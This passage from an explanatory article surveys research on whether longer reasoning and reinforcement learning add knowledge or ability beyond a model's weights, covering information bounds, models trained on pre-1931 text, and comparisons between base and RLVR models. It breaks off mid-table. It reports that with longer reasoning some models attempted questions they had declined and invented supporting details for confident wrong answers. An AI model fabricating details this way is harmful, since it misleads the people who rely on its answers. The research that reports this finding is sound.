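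The theorem uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the number of bits of uncertainty about X that knowing Y removes. Let M be the trained model, T the transcript of everything it writes while working on the question, and R its final answer. The truth can affect M through the training data. After training, each prompt in the procedure depends only on the question, the text so far and chance, and each reply depends only on the prompt and the weights. So if the true answer were different but the weights were the same, every possible transcript would be exactly as probable as before. The transcript can therefore carry information about A only if the weights already do. The final answer is computed from the transcript, and processing a text can't add information about something outside it. Together, these steps give

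I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; M | c).

A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy. With information measured in bits,

P(wrong) ≥ 1 − (I(A; M | c) + 1) / log₂ m.

If a model's weights contain no information about a person's birthday, one of 365 possible dates, the model must be wrong at least 88% of the time. The formula gives a loose lower bound, since a blind guess is wrong 99.7% of the time, but the bound does not depend on the number of attempts.

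A model could name all 365 dates and so cover the right answer, but nothing in the transcript would show which date was right. A verifier with access to the correct date could identify it, but the theorem excludes outside sources. Coverage on factual questions can therefore grow with the number of attempts even when the model can't give a better final answer.

Zhao and colleagues call a question information-limited if the weights contain too little information about the answer for more computation alone to help. They call it compute-limited if the information is available but the model hasn't yet extracted or used it.

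The researchers developed this theory to explain the results of their tests on 14 reasoning models. They gave the models three sets of factual questions, without access to outside sources, and varied how long the models reasoned. Most models gained little or nothing from thinking longer. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed. Google's Gemini 2.5 models did improve, largely because the smallest budgets had cut their reasoning short. Taking a majority vote over as many as 15 answers also improved most models' accuracy very little.

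Longer reasoning often produced more false answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered wrongly rose by over 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. For the open model gpt-oss-20b, the rise was 25 points, and 95% of the new errors came on questions it had declined to answer with less reasoning. In one transcript, the model first suggested that a scientist had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details, and finally gave the wrong year as fairly certain. The theorem doesn't imply that models will attempt more questions as they reason for longer. But if they do, and the information in the weights limits how often they can be right, more of their answers must be false.

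Zhao and colleagues tested how access to information changes the effect of reasoning by giving GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, with and without a search tool. With the tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without it, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens without becoming more accurate, and the share of wrong answers rose by more than ten percentage points.

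Zhao and colleagues use the runs with search as their example of the compute-limited case, but search gave the model new information as well as more compute. Their test of turning reasoning on avoids this problem, because the model had no outside source with or without reasoning. GPT-5 answered 20.1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly with minimal reasoning and 41.4% with an average of 477 reasoning tokens. The facts behind the extra correct answers must already have been in the weights. Two small Qwen3 models gained nothing on the same questions, perhaps because they had never stored the facts.

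### Why the bound leaves mathematics open

Someone can understand a question about a person's birthday perfectly and still be uncertain of the answer. By contrast, a 600-digit number with two prime factors determines those factors, so a solver that can't find them lacks computation. A short program could find them without any training by trying every possible divisor, but it would take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

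The mathematics of the bound reflects this. When the candidates are not all equally likely, Fano's inequality becomes

P(wrong) ≥ (H(A | c) − I(A; M | c) − 1) / log₂ m,

where H(A | c) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question is given. If the answer follows from the question by deduction, H is zero and so is I. The right-hand side is then negative, and a probability is never negative anyway, so the inequality sets no limit at all. A solver can also check a proposed factorisation by multiplying, with no outside source, which it can't do for a list of possible birthdays.

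Most real problems require both knowledge and reasoning. Zhao and colleagues write the answer as A = f(c, K), where K is the background knowledge the question requires and f is the reasoning that uses it. In mathematics, K includes definitions and conventions. If a problem uses an undefined technical term that the model never learned, no amount of deduction will reliably supply the definition. But a solver that is missing a theorem could in principle prove it, provided it has the axioms and definitions.

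A model could build a missing mathematical concept from simpler ideas, as it could derive a missing theorem, but it couldn't work out a missing birthday this way. Building the concept might take 20 bits of search or 2,000. The familiar argument that a fixed model can't create new information is therefore correct for arbitrary facts, but it doesn't rule out reaching new mathematics through search. It also gives no reason to expect that the search will be practical.

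### Facts that a model holds but does not state at once

Researchers can test whether a fact is missing more directly than by counting failures, because they can show the model the text in which it probably encountered the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, did this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They gave each model the passage leading up to a fact, cut off just before the answer, and asked it to continue with reasoning switched off. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers were correct. To count the fact as known, they also required the model to answer four ordinary questions about it without the passage, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. For example, a model might correctly say where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk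 club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but, without reasoning, failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. It recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Some of those recoveries may be good guesses, and others may be facts that the passage test missed. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap between facts from popular and obscure pages was 5 percentage points in encoding and 21 in recall, so most of its trouble with obscure facts came from retrieving them.

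These results make it harder to interpret the flat curves that Zhao and colleagues found. A model may stop improving because its weights don't contain the remaining answers, or because more reasoning of the same kind doesn't find them. The theorem covers only the first possibility, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them. The Wikipedia facts may also be easier to store than the facts in SimpleQA. The problem is worse for skills, because a model learns a skill from many scattered examples and no single passage can serve as the test.

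Reasoning can help even with questions that have no steps to work through. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared three models with reasoning on and off, drawing 100 answers to each of 2,000 questions. Coverage was higher with reasoning at every number of attempts, and in some cases nearly twice as high. More varied guessing could also raise coverage. But Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning made the models they studied more consistently correct on the same question, which suggests better recall.

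Part of the benefit of reasoning doesn't depend on its content. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. A single copy of the sentence helped less. They attribute the gain to the extra computation that each token gives the network before it answers, even if the token is meaningless. The benefit on these questions stopped growing at about 2,000 tokens, longer filler made results worse, and filler never helped as much as real reasoning.

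The rest of the gain came from related facts that the model wrote down while reasoning. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. The researchers took such facts from the reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the others with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain in coverage, while meaningless text of similar length did considerably worse. Each related fact in the context makes the answer more probable, so the model can produce in a few attempts an answer that would take a great many without those facts.

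The method depends on the model getting the related facts right. Gekhman and colleagues checked each fact in the reasoning with a separate run of Gemini 2.5 Flash that could search the web. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was invented. On the other set, which asks simple questions built from templates, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of this gap arises because models invent more facts on hard questions. A smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question, but they didn't insert false facts to test whether these cause wrong answers. Whatever led the model to invent a fact in one attempt may also have made the answer wrong.

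The researchers also estimated that keeping only attempts with true intermediate facts would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the template questions. But that filter relies on web search, and a model working alone would have to judge what it recalls without outside evidence.

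## What happens when a concept is left out of training?

Showing a model the passage where a fact appeared can reveal whether it stored that fact, but no single passage contains a skill. It is easier to leave the skill out of the training text, so that we know the model didn't learn it there. Old books make this practical because their writers knew nothing of later discoveries. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed the best-known test of this kind, which is to train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, reports for China's *Science and Technology Daily* that Hassabis described this test in New Delhi in February 2026 as a check on general intelligence. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) discusses another version, with a cutoff of 1901 and special relativity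 (1905) as the target.

The cutoff date affects how much the model has to work out for itself. By 1911, Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same from inside a closed room, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. A model with that cutoff would have many of the ideas behind general relativity and would need to find the right way to combine them. The 1901 version also removes some of those ideas.

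In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that a language model could derive the consequences of general relativity from Einstein's starting assumptions, but is "structurally incapable" of arriving at those assumptions, because there was too little data in 1915 to infer them as a pattern. This is a good reason to think a model would be very unlikely to propose the assumptions, but it gives no estimate of how many attempts a model would need.

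Today's models were all trained on text about relativity, and asking them to forget it doesn't work well. *Time Machine Experiments*, a 2026 paper on models with historical cutoffs, warns that later knowledge still affects the answers, especially when it relates to the question only indirectly. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms and ask models to reconstruct the solutions. This removes the cues but leaves the knowledge in the weights, so a model that solves such a puzzle may have worked out the solution or may have recognised the discovery despite the rewording. Telling which happened requires a model trained without any text about the discovery.

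### Python for a model from 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They then tested whether models trained on such text could learn to program. They gave each model a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples in its context and measured the share of HumanEval programming problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts. They tested models trained with increasing amounts of compute and compared each with a model of the same architecture trained on web text, which includes code.

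The historical models did far worse than their twins, although they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Every correct program they wrote was either a simple one-liner, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples.

In its most interesting success, Talkie was given a cipher function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the function that decodes it. Talkie copied the encoding line and changed one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

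It might, but copying the line and changing one arithmetic sign at random would also work. The line contains four signs, and Python has five common ones (plus, minus, times, divide and remainder), so there are 16 possible edits, one of which is correct. A hundred random guesses would include the correct edit 99.8% of the time. Talkie's success rate on single attempts would be better evidence, since a model that understood the task should choose the right edit much more often than one time in 16.

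The training text also covered inverse functions. People wrote about ciphers long before 1930, and arithmetic books explain that subtraction undoes addition. The text lacked Python and the digital computer, so the test mostly measured whether a model could express old ideas in a notation it had just encountered. That is much easier than developing a whole subject, such as linear algebra, that was absent from the training text.

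The failures are also hard to interpret, because the model may be able to write longer programs but succeed too rarely for 100 attempts to show it. HumanEval checks programs by running them, so a researcher could extend the search to a million attempts without a better way of checking answers. Adding examples would be harder, because a copy of the model's card, *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, lists a context window of 2,048 tokens, which leaves little room to teach a programming language or to reason at length about it.

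Further training can supply much of what was missing. *talkie-1930-coder* is talkie's base model trained further on 100,000 records of software-repair sessions. It fixed an average of 20 out of 446 real software faults, or 4.48%, with one attempt at each. This shows that a network of this size, pre-trained on pre-1931 text, can store some programming skill once training provides it. The score can't be fairly compared with results from the Python test, which used different problems and offered only a handful of examples.

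### Quantum theory from nineteenth-century books

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, gave a model a task closer to Hassabis's. He trained the model, GPT-1900, which has 3.3 billion weights, on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. According to the model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he then pre-trained it further on physics texts, trained it on physics examples, and used reinforcement learning to reward it for reasoning about observations that nineteenth-century physics can't explain. One of these is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal.

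According to 张, who relays an account in *Nature*, Hla described such observations to the model and also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator. When asked about the photoelectric effect, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea of light quanta. Most of its answers failed, and it usually imitated the language of old physics without understanding how the phenomena were related.

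The remark about pulses is weaker evidence than it looks. Newton had argued that light consists of particles, and nineteenth-century books still discussed his theory, so the model could have found a similar phrase there. Einstein's more distinctive claim was that the energy of each quantum is proportional to the frequency of the light, and pulses alone don't imply that. Selection is also a problem, because a reader today can use knowledge of later physics to pick the promising sentence out of many bad ones. A physicist in 1899 would not have had that knowledge.

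Hla's method also gave the model a lot of help. Einstein had to notice which observations posed a problem, while this model received them in its prompts and was rewarded in training for explaining why the old physics failed. The elevator experiment supplies one of the main ideas behind general relativity. The card gives version 6 a score of 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation and names version 11 as the best performer, but we can't tell from such a score how much the model worked out itself and how much the prompts and rewards provided.

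We can learn even less from the failures, because the model is weak at much easier science. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested the model's base version on the harder part of ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. It got 23.9% right, about the same as random guessing. A model at that level would probably fail to discover relativity even if its training text contained every concept it needed.

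Models can also miss a concept even when the data imply it. 张 describes an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues, who gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system instead of a single law for all of them.

### How much exposure is enough

Researchers can choose how often an idea appears in artificial training data, whereas they have little control over what a model reads in historical text. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated arithmetic word problems from diagrams that show how quantities depend on each other. The same diagram can become a story about animals in a zoo or about teachers in schools. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty, and a solution counts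 only if every step and the final answer are correct.

The researchers trained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens each. Nearly all the problems used one common story setting and had between 2 and 20 operations. The researchers varied how much the models saw of a second, rare setting. They then applied reinforcement learning with 200,000 problems and measured how often the models solved problems in the rare setting within 128 attempts.

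| Rare setting in pre-training | Rare setting in reinforcement learning | Result in the rare setting |
|---|---|---|
| None, or 0.1%, with two-operation problems only | 50% | Little or no transfer |
| 1%, with two-operation problems only | 50% | Strong transfer, even to 20 operations |
| 1%, with two-operation problems only | 0% to 1% | Little transfer |
| 1%, with two-operation problems only | 10% | pass@128 rises by more than 76 percentage points |
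| 0.1%, with problems of every length | 0% | Substantial transfer |

Zhang and colleagues recommend covering basic skills at a density of about 1%, but their results show that whether a given share is enough depends as much on the kind of example as on the number. When a 0.1% share, or ten million tokens, contained only the simplest problems, the models failed even with half of their reinforcement learning in the rare setting. When the same share contained problems of every length, the models needed no further practice in that setting.

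The study tests whether models can apply a skill in a new setting. The models practised long chains of arithmetic in the common setting, and the rare setting used the same arithmetic with different names and relationships. A model that had never seen the rare setting may have failed because it didn't know what the words referred to. The percentages also don't apply directly to a large model, since 1% of ten trillion tokens is 100 billion, far more text than exists on most subjects.

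These thresholds concern what later training can use, but the researchers also tested sampling alone. They pre-trained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations and then, without further training, gave it 128 attempts at each test problem. It solved nearly all problems with 2 to 10 operations, some with 11 to 14, and almost none with 15 to 20. Repeated attempts therefore let a fixed model combine familiar operations into somewhat longer chains than it had seen in training. With more than 128 attempts, it might also have solved some of the longest problems.

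### Errors in both directions

A model trained without a concept could be better at discovering it than the historical models are, because those models have several other flaws. Most of their text comes from scanned pages, and the software that reads the scans makes many mistakes. In controlled tests, Levine and colleagues found that training on raw scans was 30% as efficient as training on the same texts transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

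The models are also small by current standards. Luo and colleagues, who built their own 1913 model and tested it against the others, compared talkie with GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, talkie scored 49.8% and GPT-2 XL scored 48.8%. Qwen3-4B, a recent model less than a third of talkie's size, scored 65.9%.

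Part of that difference comes from modern wording. Luo and colleagues removed scenes that required later knowledge and rewrote some of the rest in an old-fashioned style. Qwen3-4B then fell to 54.0%, close to talkie's 52.3%, while GPT-1900 rose from 32.3% to 36.0%. A Python test with instructions in modern English may put talkie at a similar disadvantage.

Comparing talkie with its twin, which has the same architecture and was trained with the same amount of compute, helps separate these problems from the effects of missing concepts. The two models did about equally well on basic language and numeracy, which suggests that talkie's trouble with Python comes largely from the lack of code in its training data. Talkie did worse on average, however, and removing questions that no one could have answered in 1930 only halved the gap. The researchers suspect that poor scans and a different mix of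 subjects explain the rest.

Leakage makes the models look better than they should. Talkie can name the American president in 1936 and give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues measured this leakage using 1,744 historical events. Talkie's chat version gave correct information about 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. When they also required the right year, the figures were 34.5% and zero.

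Those leaks are rare, but a single document could spoil a test about one discovery. Luo and colleagues traced their model's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a publication that began before 1913 and continued for decades. The catalogue listed only its first year, so the later volumes passed the date filter. Scientific journals also run for decades, so the same error is a particular danger for relativity tests.

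Modern models used in training can also introduce later ideas. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's replies while they trained the chat version, and conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 to refine it. They tried to avoid modern influence, but after this training an earlier version replied in numbered lists like those in internet articles. According to Luo and colleagues, Hla used replies from a modern model to teach GPT-1900 to follow instructions.

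The Python result is the least affected by these errors, because leaked facts about Roosevelt don't help a model write a program, and running the code tests it without relying on anyone's judgment. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that small models can make simple use of a notation absent from their training, but much less safe to conclude that they can't do more. GPT-1900's answers, whether good or bad, don't support a firm conclusion.

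### Larger models

A failure would be more informative if the historical model were larger. Levine and colleagues planned to release one comparable to GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but in September *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed talkie among the largest historical models. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT from 2022. Today's best models are far more capable than that, and the supply of text from before 1931 is fixed. Unless training comes to need much less data, models trained only on historical text can't provide a clean test at the scale where long reasoning now works best.

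Large models produce new mathematics, but their training isn't controlled in this way. In May 2026, an AI system disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. 张 reports that Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance, because the system introduced some small new abstractions instead of relying on brute search. He adds that it drew together ideas already in the mathematical literature. To tell how much of the advance came from reasoning, researchers would need to know which of those ideas the system had learned in training and how close the literature had already come to the rest of the result.

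## Does reinforcement learning add abilities the base model lacked?

The models that now solve research problems in mathematics went through both pre-training and reinforcement learning, so the ideas in their solutions could have come from either stage. Much of the reinforcement learning uses problems whose answers a program can check, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR changes the weights, so it isn't test-time reasoning, but comparing a model before and after RLVR can show how much a search through the earlier model's outputs might have found.

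If RLVR only makes the base model's own solutions more likely, then pre-training sets the limit, and a long enough search of the base model would match the trained model. If RLVR instead produces solutions that no practical search of the base model would find, further training can exceed that limit, but giving the base model more time to reason may not.

### How RLVR changes a model

In the most common method, called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, often 8 or 16. A verifier gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The software then adjusts the weights so that the tokens in better-than-average attempts become more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. The updated model goes on to the next batch of problems. How hard the software pushes on attempt i depends on its advantage,

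A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ,

where r_i is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one attempt in 16 is right, its advantage is about 3.9, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of about −0.26.

If every attempt fails, each reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero. (The software adds a tiny number to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the model then can't learn anything from the reward, so it learns least from the hardest problems.

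RLVR therefore depends on search to get started. If a model's success probability p on a problem is 0.001, a group of 16 attempts has about a 1.6% chance of including a success. If p is one in a million, it takes about 62,500 such groups on average to get one. However, p can rise in the meantime because the model also learns from other problems.

### Where the curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR, giving them up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights and an 8-billion-weight Llama model on six benchmarks, ranging from grade-school word problems to AIME, a hard American school competition. They also tested programming and mathematical questions about pictures, using starting models that had already had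 some training beyond pre-training.

With one attempt per problem, the RLVR models did better than their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RLVR version when each had 128 attempts per problem. During one training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but fell steadily with 256 attempts.

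A benchmark of two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves the first problem in 10% of attempts and the second in 1%, and RLVR changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. With one attempt at each, expected coverage rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, it falls from 96% to 51%, because the trained model almost never solves the second problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, a 2026 paper, attributes this loss of existing coverage to training that commits the model to one kind of solution.

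A crossover could hide real gains if RLVR enabled the model to solve some new problems but made it fail on a larger number it could solve before. Yue and colleagues therefore also compared which problems each model solved. On the 2024 AIME, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the RLVR model solved.

They also measured the base model's perplexity on the RLVR model's answers, using 16 answers to each of two AIME problems. Lower perplexity means the base model predicts an answer better, and the RLVR model's answers scored about the same as the lower-perplexity answers among the base model's own. The counts of solved problems are better evidence, because perplexity averages over all the tokens in an answer and can miss a few improbable decisions. In a 1,000-token answer, ten decisions that each have a probability of one in sixteen raise the perplexity by only about 3% in total,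 but they make the answer about a trillion times less probable, which is enough to make it practically unreachable by repeated sampling.

Distillation, which trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger one, had a different effect. A Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. Its training text included solutions that the base model might never have written, whereas a model trained with ordinary RLVR learns only from its own attempts.

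### Lucky answers and short training

With so many attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck or by faulty reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On the grade-school set, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the RLVR model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the same crossover appeared on programming problems, where code is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Lucky answers probably inflate the AIME curves, but they don't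 explain the whole result.

Much more RLVR might also take a model past its base, a possibility Yue and colleagues left open. ProRL, a recipe published by Mingjie Liu and colleagues in 2025, trains for more steps on a wider range of tasks. It also periodically resets the reference model, the earlier version that training keeps the model close to. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL extended what a model could solve on tasks where the base model did poorly, particularly two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. But poor performance by the base model is weaker evidence of a missing ability than complete failure, and these puzzles seem more likely to need an unfamiliar procedure than an unfamiliar concept.

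*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a test on 30 problems with 64 attempts at each. The base model solved 20 problems, and the RLVR model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved, so the team cancelled a planned longer run. But a short run can't rule out gains that appear only after long training, and the team acknowledges that it never tested ProRL's recipe.

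Later studies of small models have found slight gains alongside the sharpening. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), short training mostly improved the format of answers, while longer training also modestly improved reasoning. The researchers took 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-weight model had got wrong before training and right afterwards, and found that the original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. Its earlier failures came when it always chose the most likely token. It already got these problems right in 23.5% of single attempts, so they were not at the edge of its ability.

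In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints on grade-school problems. Its success rate rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256, so this time coverage grew. They also trained simple classifiers to detect planted reasoning mistakes from the model's internal values, which did about equally well at every checkpoint. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge. That is probably true for most of the problems, but it doesn't follow for the 2.4-point gain at 256 attempts. The model may have gone from solving those problems once in a thousand attempts to once in fifty, or it may have learned something new, and 256 attempts are too few to tell which.

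### Getting the gains without training

If RLVR only sharpens a base model, a better way of sampling from the base model should have much the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Their method, power sampling, is designed to draw whole answers with probability proportional to their base-model probability raised to the power α = 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

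Power sampling differs from lowering a model's "temperature", the usual way to make it more predictable, because lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose one first token leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%, and another leads to three answers with a probability of 20% each. With α = 2, lowering the temperature gives the two tokens weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, so it favours the second. Power sampling gives them weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it favours the first, which leads to the most probable complete answer.

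Calculating these weights for every possible text would take far too long, so the method approximates them by rewriting. It extends the answer by 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps the old or the new version by a rule that favours the more probable one. It makes ten such rewrites before adding the next 192 tokens. The method uses no verifier, but the model generates about nine times as many tokens as it would for an ordinary answer.

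On 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after GRPO. Lowering the temperature alone got about two thirds of GRPO's gain, and power sampling got most of the rest. On the HumanEval programming tasks, power sampling scored 57.3% and GRPO 53.7%, although the GRPO model had trained only on mathematics. Given many attempts per problem, power sampling solved about as many MATH problems as ordinary sampling, as we would expect if it only made solutions the base model could already produce more common.

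Karan and Du report power sampling's largest advantage over GRPO on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, where it scored 73.2% to GRPO's 13.4%. This is weak evidence about RLVR at its best, because GRPO had lowered the model's score from 21.3%. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), which develops a faster version of power sampling, also describes the GRPO model as having collapsed.

Power sampling works less well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports no consistent gain from it on AIME problems with two Qwen3 base models. On the 2024 problems, the smaller model scored 9.6% with power sampling, 10.0% with ordinary sampling and 23.1% after RLVR. Power sampling also left more answers unfinished or stuck in repetition. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) reports that power samplers don't reach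 their target distribution with a realistic amount of compute, and that choosing the best of several ordinarily sampled answers gives most of the same benefit.

Even a perfect power sampler would fail on some problems that the base model can solve. If a wrong answer is ten times as likely as the right one, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes the wrong answer 10,000 times as likely. RLVR has a verifier, so it can reinforce a right answer that has a low probability under the base model. The weak results on AIME therefore suggest that the base model's probabilities are a poor guide to which answers are right when the problems are hard. They don't show that the solutions were missing from the base model.

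Zhang, Lu and colleagues also measured how many of the RLVR model's tokens the base model needed to nearly match its score. They ran the smaller base model and its RLVR version together on 120 AIME problems. Where the two models preferred different next tokens, they used the RLVR model's choice, and elsewhere they sampled from the base model. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the RLVR model, but the mixture solved 18.4% of the problems with one attempt, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the RLVR model. Making the base model start its answer with "Alright", as the RLVR model does, raised its score to 13.2%. Forcing it to write "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered the score to 4.5%, so stopping to check helps the model only in the right places.

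The answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so four percent amounts to roughly 250 choices per answer, many of them only changes of wording. The base model might still need many attempts to get all the important ones right by chance. With 256 attempts, though, it solved 61.6% of the problems and the RLVR model solved 61.4%, so on this benchmark repeated sampling from the base model made up for the missing training. The mixture solved 67.5%. Its lead over the RLVR model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could have been due to chance.

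### When training can outrun search

Despite these results, RLVR may still take a model beyond what a practical search could reach, because training can build on its own successes. The earlier solution has ten decisions, each of which the model gets right one time in sixteen, so independent attempts would find it about once in 10^12 tries. But if the training set also includes easier problems that need only the first two decisions, the first four, and so on, the model solves the easiest ones about once in 256 attempts. RLVR can then train it to make those two decisions correctly almost every time, so the next group of problems also takes about 256 attempts. Reaching a first success at all five stages takes only about 1,300 attempts in total, although making every decision reliable takes many more.

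The model in this example learns to solve a problem that no practical search would have solved, without anyone giving it a new idea. It could already make each decision, and training taught it to combine them in a new way. This kind of training needs problems of graded difficulty or some credit for partial success.

Sun and colleagues used partial credit in an experiment published in September 2025. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tapes they carry, and invented a small programming language for it. In one family of problems, the program must accept every tape that contains a certain sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each.

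Ordinary GRPO made no progress because no attempt earned a reward. The researchers then rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed. This helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 training steps, with almost no programs passing every test. They then switched back to rewarding only complete success. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed all the tests. Then the success rate rose suddenly, and the trained model solved all the problems in the test set.

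The model gained an ability that 128 attempts before training did not reveal, but training involved far more search than that. Each step normally used 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, so the long plateau alone accounts for about 346,000 attempts, or roughly 470 for each of the 742 training problems. Training also used test results as feedback. The original model was not given a comparably large search with the same feedback, so we don't know whether one would have found some of the programs.

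It is also doubtful that the model learned a new concept; it seems more accurate to say that it learned a new way of expressing and combining old ideas. The language was new, and Sun and colleagues argue that the puzzles call for strategies unlike those of ordinary programming. But checking a tape for a sequence of colours requires tracking how much of the sequence has already appeared. This is a standard idea in computer science, and it very likely appears in the training data of any model trained on programming texts.

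Sun and colleagues' tests of transfer suggest the same conclusion. They trained models to write programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a box, then changed the task. The models did fairly well on harder versions and on combinations of skills they had learned separately, such as simulating a rotating object inside a rotating box. They did worst on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as those where special starting conditions made the motion repeat exactly.

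### Knowing the parts but not the whole

Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether RLVR can teach models to combine skills they already have. According to Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026), they first taught models the functions f and g separately and withheld the composition f(g(x)). The models then learned to compose the functions through RLVR, and the skill carried over to new settings. The gain must have been a new combination, because the researchers had already taught the models both functions.

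Qu's own experiments show how easily this can fail. They use two operations on five-digit strings: F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F to 12345 gives 23451, and then applying G gives 53451. Each test problem applies two to four operations, using both F and G. Qu prepared three small models differently, then trained them with the same RLVR. The table shows the share of test problems each model solved in one attempt, before and after RLVR.

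| Preparation | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
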